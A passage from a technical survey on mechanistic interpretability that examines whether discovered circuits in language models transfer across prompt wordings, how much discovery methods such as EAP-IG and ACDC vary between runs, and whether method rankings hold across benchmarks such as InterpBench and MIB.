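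Circuit size probably explains the pair of tasks with the most lopsided scores. One task asks for the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, and the other asks for the country of a capital city. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Hanna and colleagues note that the category circuit is much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on two tasks with no obvious connection to categories. Testing each circuit on the other's task therefore helps avoid mistaking a large circuit for a general one.

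Measuring component overlap cannot replace this test. The two circuits in the pair that transfers unevenly share 58% of their combined components. The price and sequence circuits share only slightly more, 64%, but transfer well in both directions.

A score well above 1 on new prompts means that the circuit and the model behave differently, so it does not count as successful transfer. It is a reason to look for components that the circuit leaves out or information that the ablation supplies. Both were present in the experiments with repeated names, where checking only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have missed the difference. Restoring the missing edges closed most of the gap between circuit and model on TripleIO prompts, but on DoubleIO prompts it moved the circuit's logit difference from 0.60 above the model's to 0.50 below it.

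Failed transfer is the hardest result to interpret. It shows that the circuit is not a sufficient account of the model on the new prompts, so claims about it should be limited to the wording on which it works. But failure does not necessarily mean that the model has switched to a separate mechanism. The greater-than circuit needed only three more components for rising sequences, and the agreement circuit may lack only the right neurons for one position. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports seven pairs of prompt variants, four of them from IOI, in which each variant's circuit fails on the other variant. The two circuits in each pair still share between 30% and 48% of their combined parts.

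In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a discovery method on many random subsets of the prompts and keep the components that it selects consistently. They can then prove, with high confidence, that these selections would not change if a limited number of prompts, for example five, were added, deleted or replaced. This guarantee does not cover a new template, because changing the template replaces every prompt.

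## Repeating discovery on different wordings of one task

Testing an existing circuit on new prompts shows whether it still works, but not which circuit a discovery method would find on those prompts. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore ran the same discovery method separately on each wording of a task and compared the results. The circuits usually differ, but it is harder to tell whether the model processes the wordings differently or the method produces different circuits for the same mechanism.

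### How much circuits vary without any rewording

These comparisons need a baseline, because a method can return different circuits for two samples of the same kind of prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat discovery as an estimate from a sample. For an edge $e$, the quantity of interest is

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\big[S(e, x, x')\big]$$

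where $S$ is the change in the metric on the clean prompt $x$ when the edge takes its value from the corrupted prompt $x'$, and the average covers all the prompt pairs that the task could supply. A method sees only a finite set of pairs, averages their scores and keeps the highest-scoring edges. If the effect of an edge varies a lot between prompts, its average is imprecise. The cut-off can then turn a small change in the average into the presence or absence of an edge.

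Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI prompts and found that these effects vary widely between prompts. The instability is therefore present even without the approximation errors that fast methods such as EAP add. They also reran the whole search on 100 datasets for each task, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. The circuits differed substantially even though such datasets share many prompts. Paraphrasing the prompts also changed the circuits.

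Part of this variation comes from the scoring formula. The average gradient in EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, even if the signal does nearly all its moving in one of them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, weight each gradient by the movement in its own step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

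Here $M$ is the metric, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of $K$ steps, and $a^k$ is one component of the edge's signal at that point. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and stays there, while the gradient is 2 during the first step and 0 afterwards, so the metric rises by 2. EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and the new formula gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2.

Wu and colleagues call the resulting method CEAP (conductance-based EAP). For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and measured the overlap between the circuits, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, at similar faithfulness. Better scoring can therefore reduce the variation between samples, but it does not make different wordings yield the same circuit.

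### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

The widest comparison of wordings is in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Daking Rai, Mor Geva and Ziyu Yao. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, a model reads, for example, that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, and should then complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". The IOI variants change the order of the names, use the passive voice, add a third person, insert a sentence that repeats the recipient's name, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y".

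They ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts of each variant and kept the top 5% of edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out tasks that a model did badly on.

To test whether the circuit $C_i$ from variant $i$ transfers to variant $j$, they compare it with the circuit found on $j$ itself, using 200 held-out prompts $D_j$:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

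Some shortfall will arise by chance, so they estimate a noise floor for each variant. They resample its test prompts twice, compare the same circuit's faithfulness scores on the two samples, and repeat this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference that only 5% of the repetitions exceed, and the median floor is 5.6 percentage points. Transfer fails if $\Delta_{i \to j}$ is larger than the higher of the two variants' floors. They pair only variants that differ in a single respect, which gives 136 pairs across the three models.

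| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, all three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small alone | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. On GPT-2 small, none of the seven IOI pairs transfers both ways, and only the pair of names and letters fails in both directions. On the letter prompts, the circuit found with names scores 0.56, while the circuit found with letters scores 0.83. On the name prompts, the letter circuit scores 0.60 and the name circuit scores 0.73.

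Many of the one-way failures are weaker evidence of different processing than they appear. In GPT-2 small, the circuit from IOI prompts that mention the giver first scores 0.85 on passive sentences and 0.89 on prompts with the extra sentence. The circuits that EAP-IG found on those two variants score only 0.52 and 0.56 on their own prompts. So when the passive circuit falls short on giver-first prompts, with 0.72 against 0.85, the reason may be that the search did badly on passive sentences rather than that GPT-2 processes them differently.

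The criterion also doesn't penalize overshooting. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scores 1.11. This counts as successful transfer, although the circuit's margin is about twice the model's. On addition, by contrast, shortfalls of about 3 percentage points count as failures. The noise floor accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of discovery prompts, which Méloux and colleagues found to matter.

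Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlap by 0.58, while random sets of this size overlap by 0.026. The median overlap between variants is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer only one way, and 0.45 for pairs that fail both ways. So for most pairs, changing the wording alters the circuit only slightly more than changing the sample does.

Overlap can also fail to predict where transfer fails. In Qwen's lists of eight objects, the overlap between the circuits for two positions falls steadily as the positions get farther apart, down to 0.41 between the first and the last. The circuit for the first position scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on each of the first seven positions, but only 0.27 on the eighth, where the native circuit scores 0.93.

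### One circuit for two tasks

A search can also hide differences between prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao showed this by mixing two tasks in one dataset and asking EAP-IG for a single circuit. With addition and entity binding in Llama, the faithfulness scores were:

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
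| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two specialised circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the tasks must rely on largely different components. The mixed circuit is as faithful as the specialised one on addition and more faithful on entity binding. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could reasonably conclude that Llama has one mechanism for both tasks.

The mixed circuit contains parts of two mechanisms. Of its edges, 28% occur in both the separate addition and entity-binding circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

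All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit. It still matches the addition circuit's score, so more than half of the addition circuit must be unnecessary for that score. A limit of 5% of the edges is evidently high enough for one circuit to include two mechanisms, and a lower limit might make such mixtures easier to notice.

GPT-2 small gives a similar result for IOI and sequence completion. The sequence circuit scores −0.47 on IOI, worse than the empty circuit, while the mixed circuit scores 0.63 on both tasks. The pattern also holds with direct patching instead of the gradient approximation. Once IOI makes up 40% of the prompts, the mixed circuit does as well on IOI as one found on IOI alone.

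Merging does not always happen. When Rai, Geva and Yao used plain EAP on the addition and entity-binding mixture, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only one task. They say that merging can happen without faithfulness revealing it, but they don't describe it as the usual outcome. It is still a problem for ordinary testbeds. The standard IOI dataset mixes templates and name orders, and a good average score on it could reflect one mechanism or several.

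### Grouping prompts before the search

Their remedy is to sort the prompts first and run discovery on each group. The version they tested works as follows.

1. Compute EAP-IG scores for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in the set.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster them, so that prompts with similar edges end up together.
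4. Run an ordinary discovery method on each cluster.

On datasets that mixed several tasks, each cluster contained prompts from only one task in all three models. This is a fairly easy test, since the text alone is probably enough to distinguish prompts about boxes from prompts about sums.

Within a task, clustering did best on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits don't transfer in either direction. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for a random split. The resulting circuits divided the two variants between them clearly in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth. Random splits produced such a division in two pairs. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting.

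For these tests within a task, Rai, Geva and Yao had to set the number of groups themselves. The method's automatic rule produced a median of ten groups where there were only two or three variants. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common and which group a new prompt belongs to. The method groups prompts by their edge scores, so if two sets of edges can perform the same function, prompts might fall into separate groups even when the model solves them in the same way.

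For IOI in GPT-2 small, the clusters roughly follow name order, with the passive prompts spread among them. This agrees with the study by Gabriel Franco and colleagues that used another method to trace a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that study also found recurring families of IOI prompts in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, but did not test whether one family's circuits work on another's prompts.

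### Agreement templates with almost no edges in common

The most extreme difference between wordings appears in the subject–verb agreement task. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from 15 templates, each in a singular and a plural version, and used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for every prompt. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was on average within 0.2 of the ideal value of 1. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

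Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. Judging only from the templates, the groups might differ in the position of the noun that determines the verb's form. In six of the 15 patterns this noun is the last word, as in "The book", so its grammatical number is already available where the model predicts the verb. In the other nine it comes earlier, and attention heads have to carry the information forward. If the groups divide this way, that would explain why GPT-2 small uses different edges for them.

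Such a difference does not always require a new circuit, though. Yao and colleagues found a small agreement circuit in Pythia-1b on sentences like "The guard near the doctors", and it kept most of its effect when the prompt was just "The guard". The two studies used different models and tests, so their results do not contradict each other.

Wu and colleagues also found that circuits vary with the template in Pythia-160M and for the IOI and greater-than tasks. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can word a task in countless ways, but this does not follow from the agreement result alone. Thirty templates produced only two clearly separate groups, so the number of circuits may grow much more slowly than the number of wordings. Their worry about using circuits to control a model is more immediate, since in one case they patched a circuit from one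 sentence into another to encourage a plural verb, and the model favoured the singular.

In sparse code-writing models from earlier work, which were trained with most of their weights at zero, the circuits found on different templates overlapped more as sparsity increased. This was the hoped-for result, since sparsity might force a model to reuse one circuit for every template. But the overlap between unrelated tasks also rose, by a comparable amount on one of the two tasks tested. The overlap may have risen only because the models had fewer components to share among everything they do.

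### Different edges that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues, makes the strongest argument against treating different circuits as different mechanisms. It keeps the task and sentence structure fixed and varies only how common the words are. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten distractors and the first five words again, after which the model should repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

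The circuits look specialised when judged only by their edges. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlap more than two from different bands, by a tiny but statistically reliable margin. In the largest model, the overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so most of the variation appears even when the band stays the same. Rare words also yield larger circuits in all but the smallest model.

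To find out what the band-specific edges do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started from a core of edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They added the edges that it had selected only for band $b$ and measured the gain in accuracy $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ on each band $b'$. The transfer efficiency compares the average gain on the other conditions with the gain on the band itself:

$$\mathrm{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over } b' \neq b}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

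Edges that improved accuracy only on their own band would give a value near 0. The five models averaged between 81% and 97%. In the largest model, band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by about one point.

These edges clearly matter, but hardly any are irreplaceable. Only about 1% appeared in all three runs on their own band. In the four larger models, a circuit of the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. The likely explanation is that the models have several interchangeable routes for the same signal. ACDC keeps one and cuts the rest, and a slight change in the prompts can change which one it keeps.

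Repeated runs on the same band support the same conclusion. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. A smaller repetition with subject–verb agreement gave transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across three bands with words of matched length. Circuits did reliably better on their own band in only one of the five models, by 1.9 percentage points.

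The choice of what to preserve can hide these differences. If the test keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, not just the selected edges, the accuracy of the shared core rises by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits could then look equivalent because the test has restored the connections where they differ.

The results do not rule out every difference between bands. In the copying task with resample ablation, band-specific edges had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the ablation method, since it disappears with zero ablation and is not statistically significant with mean ablation. But zero ablation leaves the larger models' circuits nearly useless, so there is little left to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models is about 5 to 7 points, which is larger than with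 resample ablation but too uncertain to be significant.

They also replaced the model's internal state at the last position with its state on a prompt from another band, and the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence of a shared computation than the transfer of the edges, because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the state may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed even if the model had reached that answer differently for rare and common words.

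### Separating a second mechanism from a second description

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their procedure could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token selects one of two rules. Under one rule, the model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, and under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and answers from a memorised table.

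Before searching for circuits, they ablated whole groups of components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The ablations therefore showed, without any discovery method, that the two rules depended on different components.

ACDC's circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 between repeated runs on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer efficiency of −6%. With the frequency bands, by contrast, repeated runs on one band differed almost as much as runs on different bands, and edges specific to one band also helped on the others. The control is artificial, however, and two mechanisms in a pretrained model might overlap far more.

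The comparison suggests that a claim of separate mechanisms needs three kinds of evidence. First, the circuits should differ more between wordings than between repeated searches on one wording. Second, when added to a core that both circuits share, edges specific to one wording should help much less on the other. Third, and most convincingly, damaging certain components of the otherwise intact model should impair its performance on only one of the wordings. This last test does not depend on which of several interchangeable edges a search chose.

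Failure to transfer in one direction is not enough to show that a model uses different mechanisms for two variants of a task. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words reached 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found on rare words reached 92.1% on common ones. This gap could well count as a one-way failure under the criterion of Rai, Geva and Yao, yet the edges specific to each frequency band were almost fully interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Size cannot explain the 86 one-way pairs, because every circuit in them has the same share of edges. Those pairs might instead reflect differences in how well the search worked on each variant.

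The seven pairs that fail both ways are better candidates, though some failures are marginal. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position falls 5.9 points short on the fourth, just above the noise floor of 5.3. Names against letters is the most persuasive case because it fails both ways in all three models, with overlaps of 0.30 to 0.39. Induction heads are a plausible reason. A letter prompt ends in "Person", which has already appeared three times with a letter after it, and induction heads could use those occurrences to find the candidate answers. A prompt with names ends in "to" and has no such cue.

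Even here, the circuits might share most of their mechanism and differ only in how they find the candidates. If so, a few extra components might be enough to repair each circuit, as they were for the greater-than circuit on rising sequences. Adding the name-specific and letter-specific edges to their shared core, as in the frequency experiment, would show how much of the difference matters.

High overlap doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites the study of individual IOI prompts, which found that the same name-moving head can keep its general role while carrying different internal signals on different templates. A list of edges would not show this difference. A head can also use the same connection at different token positions, but most automated methods, including the version of ACDC in the frequency experiment, include or exclude each edge for all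 positions together. They could therefore miss a real change of mechanism as well as report one that isn't there.

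## Whether method rankings carry over to other benchmarks

Circuits often fail to carry over from one wording to another, and the methods that find them may also fail to carry over to other benchmarks. The people who developed most of these methods already knew what the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits look like. They could fit a method to these testbeds by choosing the settings that score best, publishing it only if it wins there, or training it on the reference circuits. A method fitted in any of these ways should rank lower on a benchmark that its developers did not have.

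### Choosing settings by the test score

Running a discovery method requires choosing a threshold, a metric, an ablation and a set of corrupted prompts. Researchers who have a reference circuit can easily try several options and keep the best, as O'Neill and Bui openly did when they picked their threshold and their greater-than corruptions. These choices can matter more than the method. On greater-than, changing ACDC's metric shifts its AUC more than switching to another method.

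In *S3martCirc*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2027) show how a reference circuit can influence the choice of a method's settings. Their method learns which attention heads and MLP neurons matter, and whether each one mainly transforms information or passes it on. One setting balances staying close to the model's output against giving the right answer, and another controls how much of the training goes into assigning the two roles. They tried five values of each on IOI in GPT-2 small. For each value, they measured how much removing the circuit hurts the model and how much of the hand-found reference circuit the method recovers. This is a reasonable way to study sensitivity, but anyone who then adopts the best values can't use IOI recovery as independent evidence, because the choice of values already depended partly on the reference circuit.

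Tan and colleagues trained 46 versions of a circuit predictor and chose one using models that they kept apart from the test set. The chosen version has a median AUC of 0.946 on the 16 test models, while the version that happens to do best on them has 0.962. Reporting the latter would have raised the median by 0.016 without improving the method. For comparison, letting the predictor share information between connected edges, which is the method's central idea, adds 0.020.

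### Publishing only the winners

A similar bias can arise even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose twenty teams each invent an equally good method, and chance differences in set-up give their AUCs a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the highest score will be about 0.056 above the methods' true level, which is more than ACDC's average lead of 0.046 over Subnetwork Probing in the original comparison. If only the team with that score publishes, readers will mistakenly think that methods have improved.

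Measuring this bias directly would require a record of the methods that teams tried and dropped. As a weaker test, we can use published papers to check whether a method still wins when someone else runs the comparison. On InterpBench, EAP-IG still beat EAP, and ACDC still beat the component version of Subnetwork Probing, but EAP's advantage over ACDC did not hold up.

Zheng and colleagues' comparison is harsher on earlier methods. They removed each method's circuit from the model and measured how far accuracy fell. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average drops were:

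| Method | Drop in accuracy when its circuit is removed |
|---|---|
| S3martCirc | 96% |
| Activation patching, one component at a time | 71% |
| Attribution patching | 13% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.2% |
| Edge Pruning, adapted to components | 0% |
| Random components | 0% |
| IBCircuit | No connected circuit found |

By this measure, Edge Pruning and IBCircuit, two of the best-regarded methods, do no better than chance. Their original papers may still be right, because both methods look for a circuit that is sufficient for the task, while this test measures whether the circuit is necessary. In a model with backup heads, removing a sufficient circuit may do little harm. Zheng and colleagues also had to adapt Edge Pruning from edges to components, and they ran every method on heads and single neurons together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, so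 this search is very different from the one most of these methods were designed for. New methods may tend to win in their own papers partly because their authors choose the conditions of the comparison.

### Training a method on the answers

Tan and colleagues deliberately trained a method, Graph Circuit Learning, on reference circuits. It treats a transformer's components and edges as a graph and trains one graph neural network, whose units exchange information along the graph's connections, to predict which edges belong to a planted circuit. For each edge, the network receives the clean and corrupted signals and the gradient at the receiving component. After training, it can score the edges of a model it was not trained on.

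The reason for using a graph network is that edges interact. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes in the task metric when each of two edges alone takes its corrupted value, and let $\delta_{12}$ be the change when both do. Their interaction is

$$\delta_{12} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2)$$

If either edge is enough for the task, corrupting one changes nothing, so both single effects are 0. If corrupting both lowers the metric by 3, the interaction is −3. A method that scores edges one at a time cannot express this. For two edges that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues prove that, when the changes are small and the metric is smooth, the interaction is approximately

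$$\Delta m_1^{\top}\, Q\, \Delta m_2$$

where $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ are the changes in the two signals and $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it leaves this term out.

Tan and colleagues had few planted circuits to train on, because 21 of the 30 models they tried to add to InterpBench failed their behaviour check. Many InterpBench models also share a circuit, so a random split would have put test circuits in the network's training data. To prevent this, they grouped models with matching programs, behaviour or circuits and placed each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. This left 25 models for training, from only seven groups, and 16 for testing.

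The training helped surprisingly little. EAP-IG, which isn't trained on reference circuits, had a higher median AUC on the test models than the trained network. How the network compares with plain EAP depends on the metric. Its average precision, which summarises how many of the top-ranked edges are right as the circuit grows, was 0.489, compared with 0.487 for EAP. The network's inputs contain everything needed to compute EAP's score, so it seems to have learned little more than that from the planted circuits. Tan and colleagues also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks, and fitted it to each model's outputs without using the circuit. Its average precision was 0.553.

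So far there is little sign that training on reference circuits gives a method an unfair advantage, even on new circuits of the same kind. A larger collection of planted circuits could change this. Because all 41 models were trained with SIIT, the split also cannot show whether the network has learned something about circuits in general or only about SIIT models. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting and leave larger models to future work.

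Other learned methods do not use reference circuits. Tan and colleagues' MechRL, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a search policy, then applies it to new behaviours. Its rewards come from interventions on the model, so it has no list of correct edges to memorise, but it could still overfit to the kind of intervention that determines the reward.

### What MIB does differently

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB with this kind of overfitting in mind. They chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them extensively, and two other tasks because researchers had not. They warn that returning to the same tasks can lead to "hill-climbing on narrow distributions", and say that new models and tasks could confirm whether earlier advances were real.

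One of the two less studied tasks is multiple-choice question answering. Its 260 questions contain their own answers, as in "A box is brown. What color is a box?", so the model only has to pick the right letter. The other task is the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions that people also use to test language models' general ability. Mueller and colleagues say theirs is the first causal study of how models answer ARC questions. They analyse the 5,000 easy and 2,500 hard questions separately.

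They use four existing language models, whose accuracy on the tasks differs greatly:

| Model | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 100% | 30% | 33% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 82% | 100% | 74% | 62% | 79% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 69% | 92% | 95% | 89% | 93% | 79% |

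GPT-2 small can do only IOI, so it can't be used to test methods on the less familiar tasks. If a method does well on IOI in GPT-2 small and badly on science questions in Llama, the difference could come from the task or the model. Comparing tasks within Qwen or within Gemma makes it easier to isolate the effect of the task.

MIB also removes most of the choices that researchers could use to tune a method to its test. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, and the metric is always the difference between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers. Researchers find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set and check progress on a public test set. They then submit their circuits for a final score on a private test set, whose prompts they cannot see. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public training or test data. This guards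 against circuits that depend on particular words, though new words are a smaller change than new sentence structures.

Researchers submit circuits to MIB at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. MIB's two scores summarise faithfulness over these sizes. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so its best value is 0.

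These averages favour large circuits, much as the AUC does. Because the ten sizes are unevenly spaced and the points are joined with straight lines, circuits with at least a fifth of the edges (around 6,500 or more in GPT-2 small) get 85% of the weight. Circuits with up to 5% of the edges get only about 7%. A method whose circuits fail completely up to that size and work perfectly above it would have a CMD of about 0.07, which looks good even though the method never finds a small circuit that works.

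In a real network, nobody knows the best achievable CPR or CMD. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench, and used the AUC to score how well each method recovers that circuit's edges.

Attribution methods, such as EAP and EAP-IG, and methods that optimise a mask did best overall on MIB. Researchers had developed both kinds largely on IOI and similar prompts, but both still led on a benchmark that includes science questions. This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that progress on templated tasks was only overfitting. But the result concerns broad families of methods and does not test the older rankings involving ACDC or Subnetwork Probing, because MIB's baselines include neither.

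A hidden test set does not prevent people from optimising for the score. In the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, which used MIB, the best entry for IOI in GPT-2 small had a CPR of 2.43. The complete model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition and carries a quarter of the weight in CPR, so the smaller circuits must have had an average faithfulness of about 2.9, which means their margin was nearly three times the complete model's.

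### The rankings side by side

The table compares the methods across the testbeds. Its two numerical columns give averages over the 16 models in Tan and colleagues' rerun. All 16 have planted circuits, and 15 come from InterpBench.

| Method | Hand-found circuits | InterpBench, AUC in the first study | Rerun, average precision | Rerun, CMD (lower is better) | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Ahead of Subnetwork Probing with KL divergence, behind it with task metrics | Level with EAP-IG | 0.581 | 0.043 | Not included |
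| Subnetwork Probing, edges | Not in the original comparison | Slightly behind ACDC | 0.509 | 0.047 | Not included |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | Behind ACDC with KL divergence, ahead with task metrics | Clearly behind ACDC | 0.352 | 0.138 | Not included |
| EAP | Ahead of ACDC on two of three tasks | Far behind ACDC | 0.487 | 0.168 | In one of the two leading families |
| EAP-IG | Ahead of EAP on greater-than, about level on IOI | Level with ACDC | 0.615 | 0.054 | In one of the two leading families |

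EAP-IG is the only method that does well in every column. EAP's results vary the most. It beats ACDC on two of the hand-found circuits, does badly in the first InterpBench study and belongs to a leading family on MIB. Its poor InterpBench result is more likely due to the very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found in that benchmark's models than to overfitting. If overfitting explained EAP's early success, its family should have done badly on MIB as well.

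The ranking also depends on the score, even when the models and their circuits stay the same. By median AUC over all thresholds, EAP comes third in the rerun, well ahead of both versions of Subnetwork Probing. By CMD, EAP comes last, and the edge version of Subnetwork Probing is almost level with ACDC. Subnetwork Probing does well on CMD because it trains its masks to preserve the model's output, which is what CMD measures. EAP probably misses an occasional indispensable edge, which has little effect on its AUC but makes its CMD much worse.

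Tan and colleagues' own method shows the same split more strongly. Its median AUC at ten circuit sizes is slightly above those of ACDC and EAP, but its CMD of 0.179 is worse than any in the table. They suggest training on the known edges and faithfulness together.

A ranking on planted models also doesn't show how well a method handles components that work against the right answer, which matter in GPT-2. In the rerun, each method's CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, the full width of the curve from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. This can happen only if the circuits practically never outperform the complete model, so the two scores contain the same information. In GPT-2 small, the scores can differ widely, because leaving out the negative heads can push a circuit's faithfulness well above 1.

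### IOI recovery as a check on new methods

Researchers continue to use the hand-found IOI circuit to argue that a new method works. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe CircuitKIT, a library with thirteen discovery algorithms. They have tested six on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but have validated the other seven, all variants of EAP, only on IOI in GPT-2. The library labels these seven as research versions, which at least warns users.

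CircuitKIT also measures generalisation by comparing a circuit's score on IOI with its score on DoubleIO prompts, which repeat both names. By default, Seth and colleagues divide the circuit's raw metric on the new prompts by its metric on the original ones. Measurements by Nainani and colleagues show how this can mislead. The hand-found circuit's logit difference fell from 3.119 to 2.722, which would give a transfer score of 0.87 and suggest that the circuit transfers well. But the full model's logit difference fell further, from 3.484 to 2.118, so the circuit no longer matched it. Dividing the two faithfulness values instead gives 1.44, which looks like even better transfer, but values above 1 are also a warning.

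IOI is still worth keeping as a test. It takes little compute, everyone can compare results, and some of its heads have such clear effects that failing to find them suggests a bug. Flipping the sign of a score or reading an activation from the wrong place would probably show up at once. Attention patterns and targeted interventions also support the hand-found circuit, in addition to faithfulness scores.

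Zheng and colleagues rely more heavily on the test, since they take IOI recovery as a reason to trust their method on tasks without a reference circuit. They say that full recovery is impossible because there are so many components to choose from, but a circuit of 50 components could include all 26 heads. Their IOI prompts also follow a single template, in which the person who gives the object is always named first.

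Their results give a small test of whether IOI recovery predicts success elsewhere. Activation patching recovers about as much of the IOI circuit as S3martCirc, but the two methods do not always perform equally well on another task, completing a three-letter acronym. In Qwen, removing either method's circuit eliminates all correct answers. In Llama, activation patching finds no connected circuit, while removing S3martCirc's circuit lowers accuracy by 57%. S3martCirc also recovered only four of the eight heads in an acronym circuit that other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2.

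Researchers could easily run a larger version of this test. They could measure how much of the IOI circuit each of MIB's methods recovers in GPT-2 small, then check whether this recovery predicts the methods' CMD on multiple-choice and science questions in the other models.
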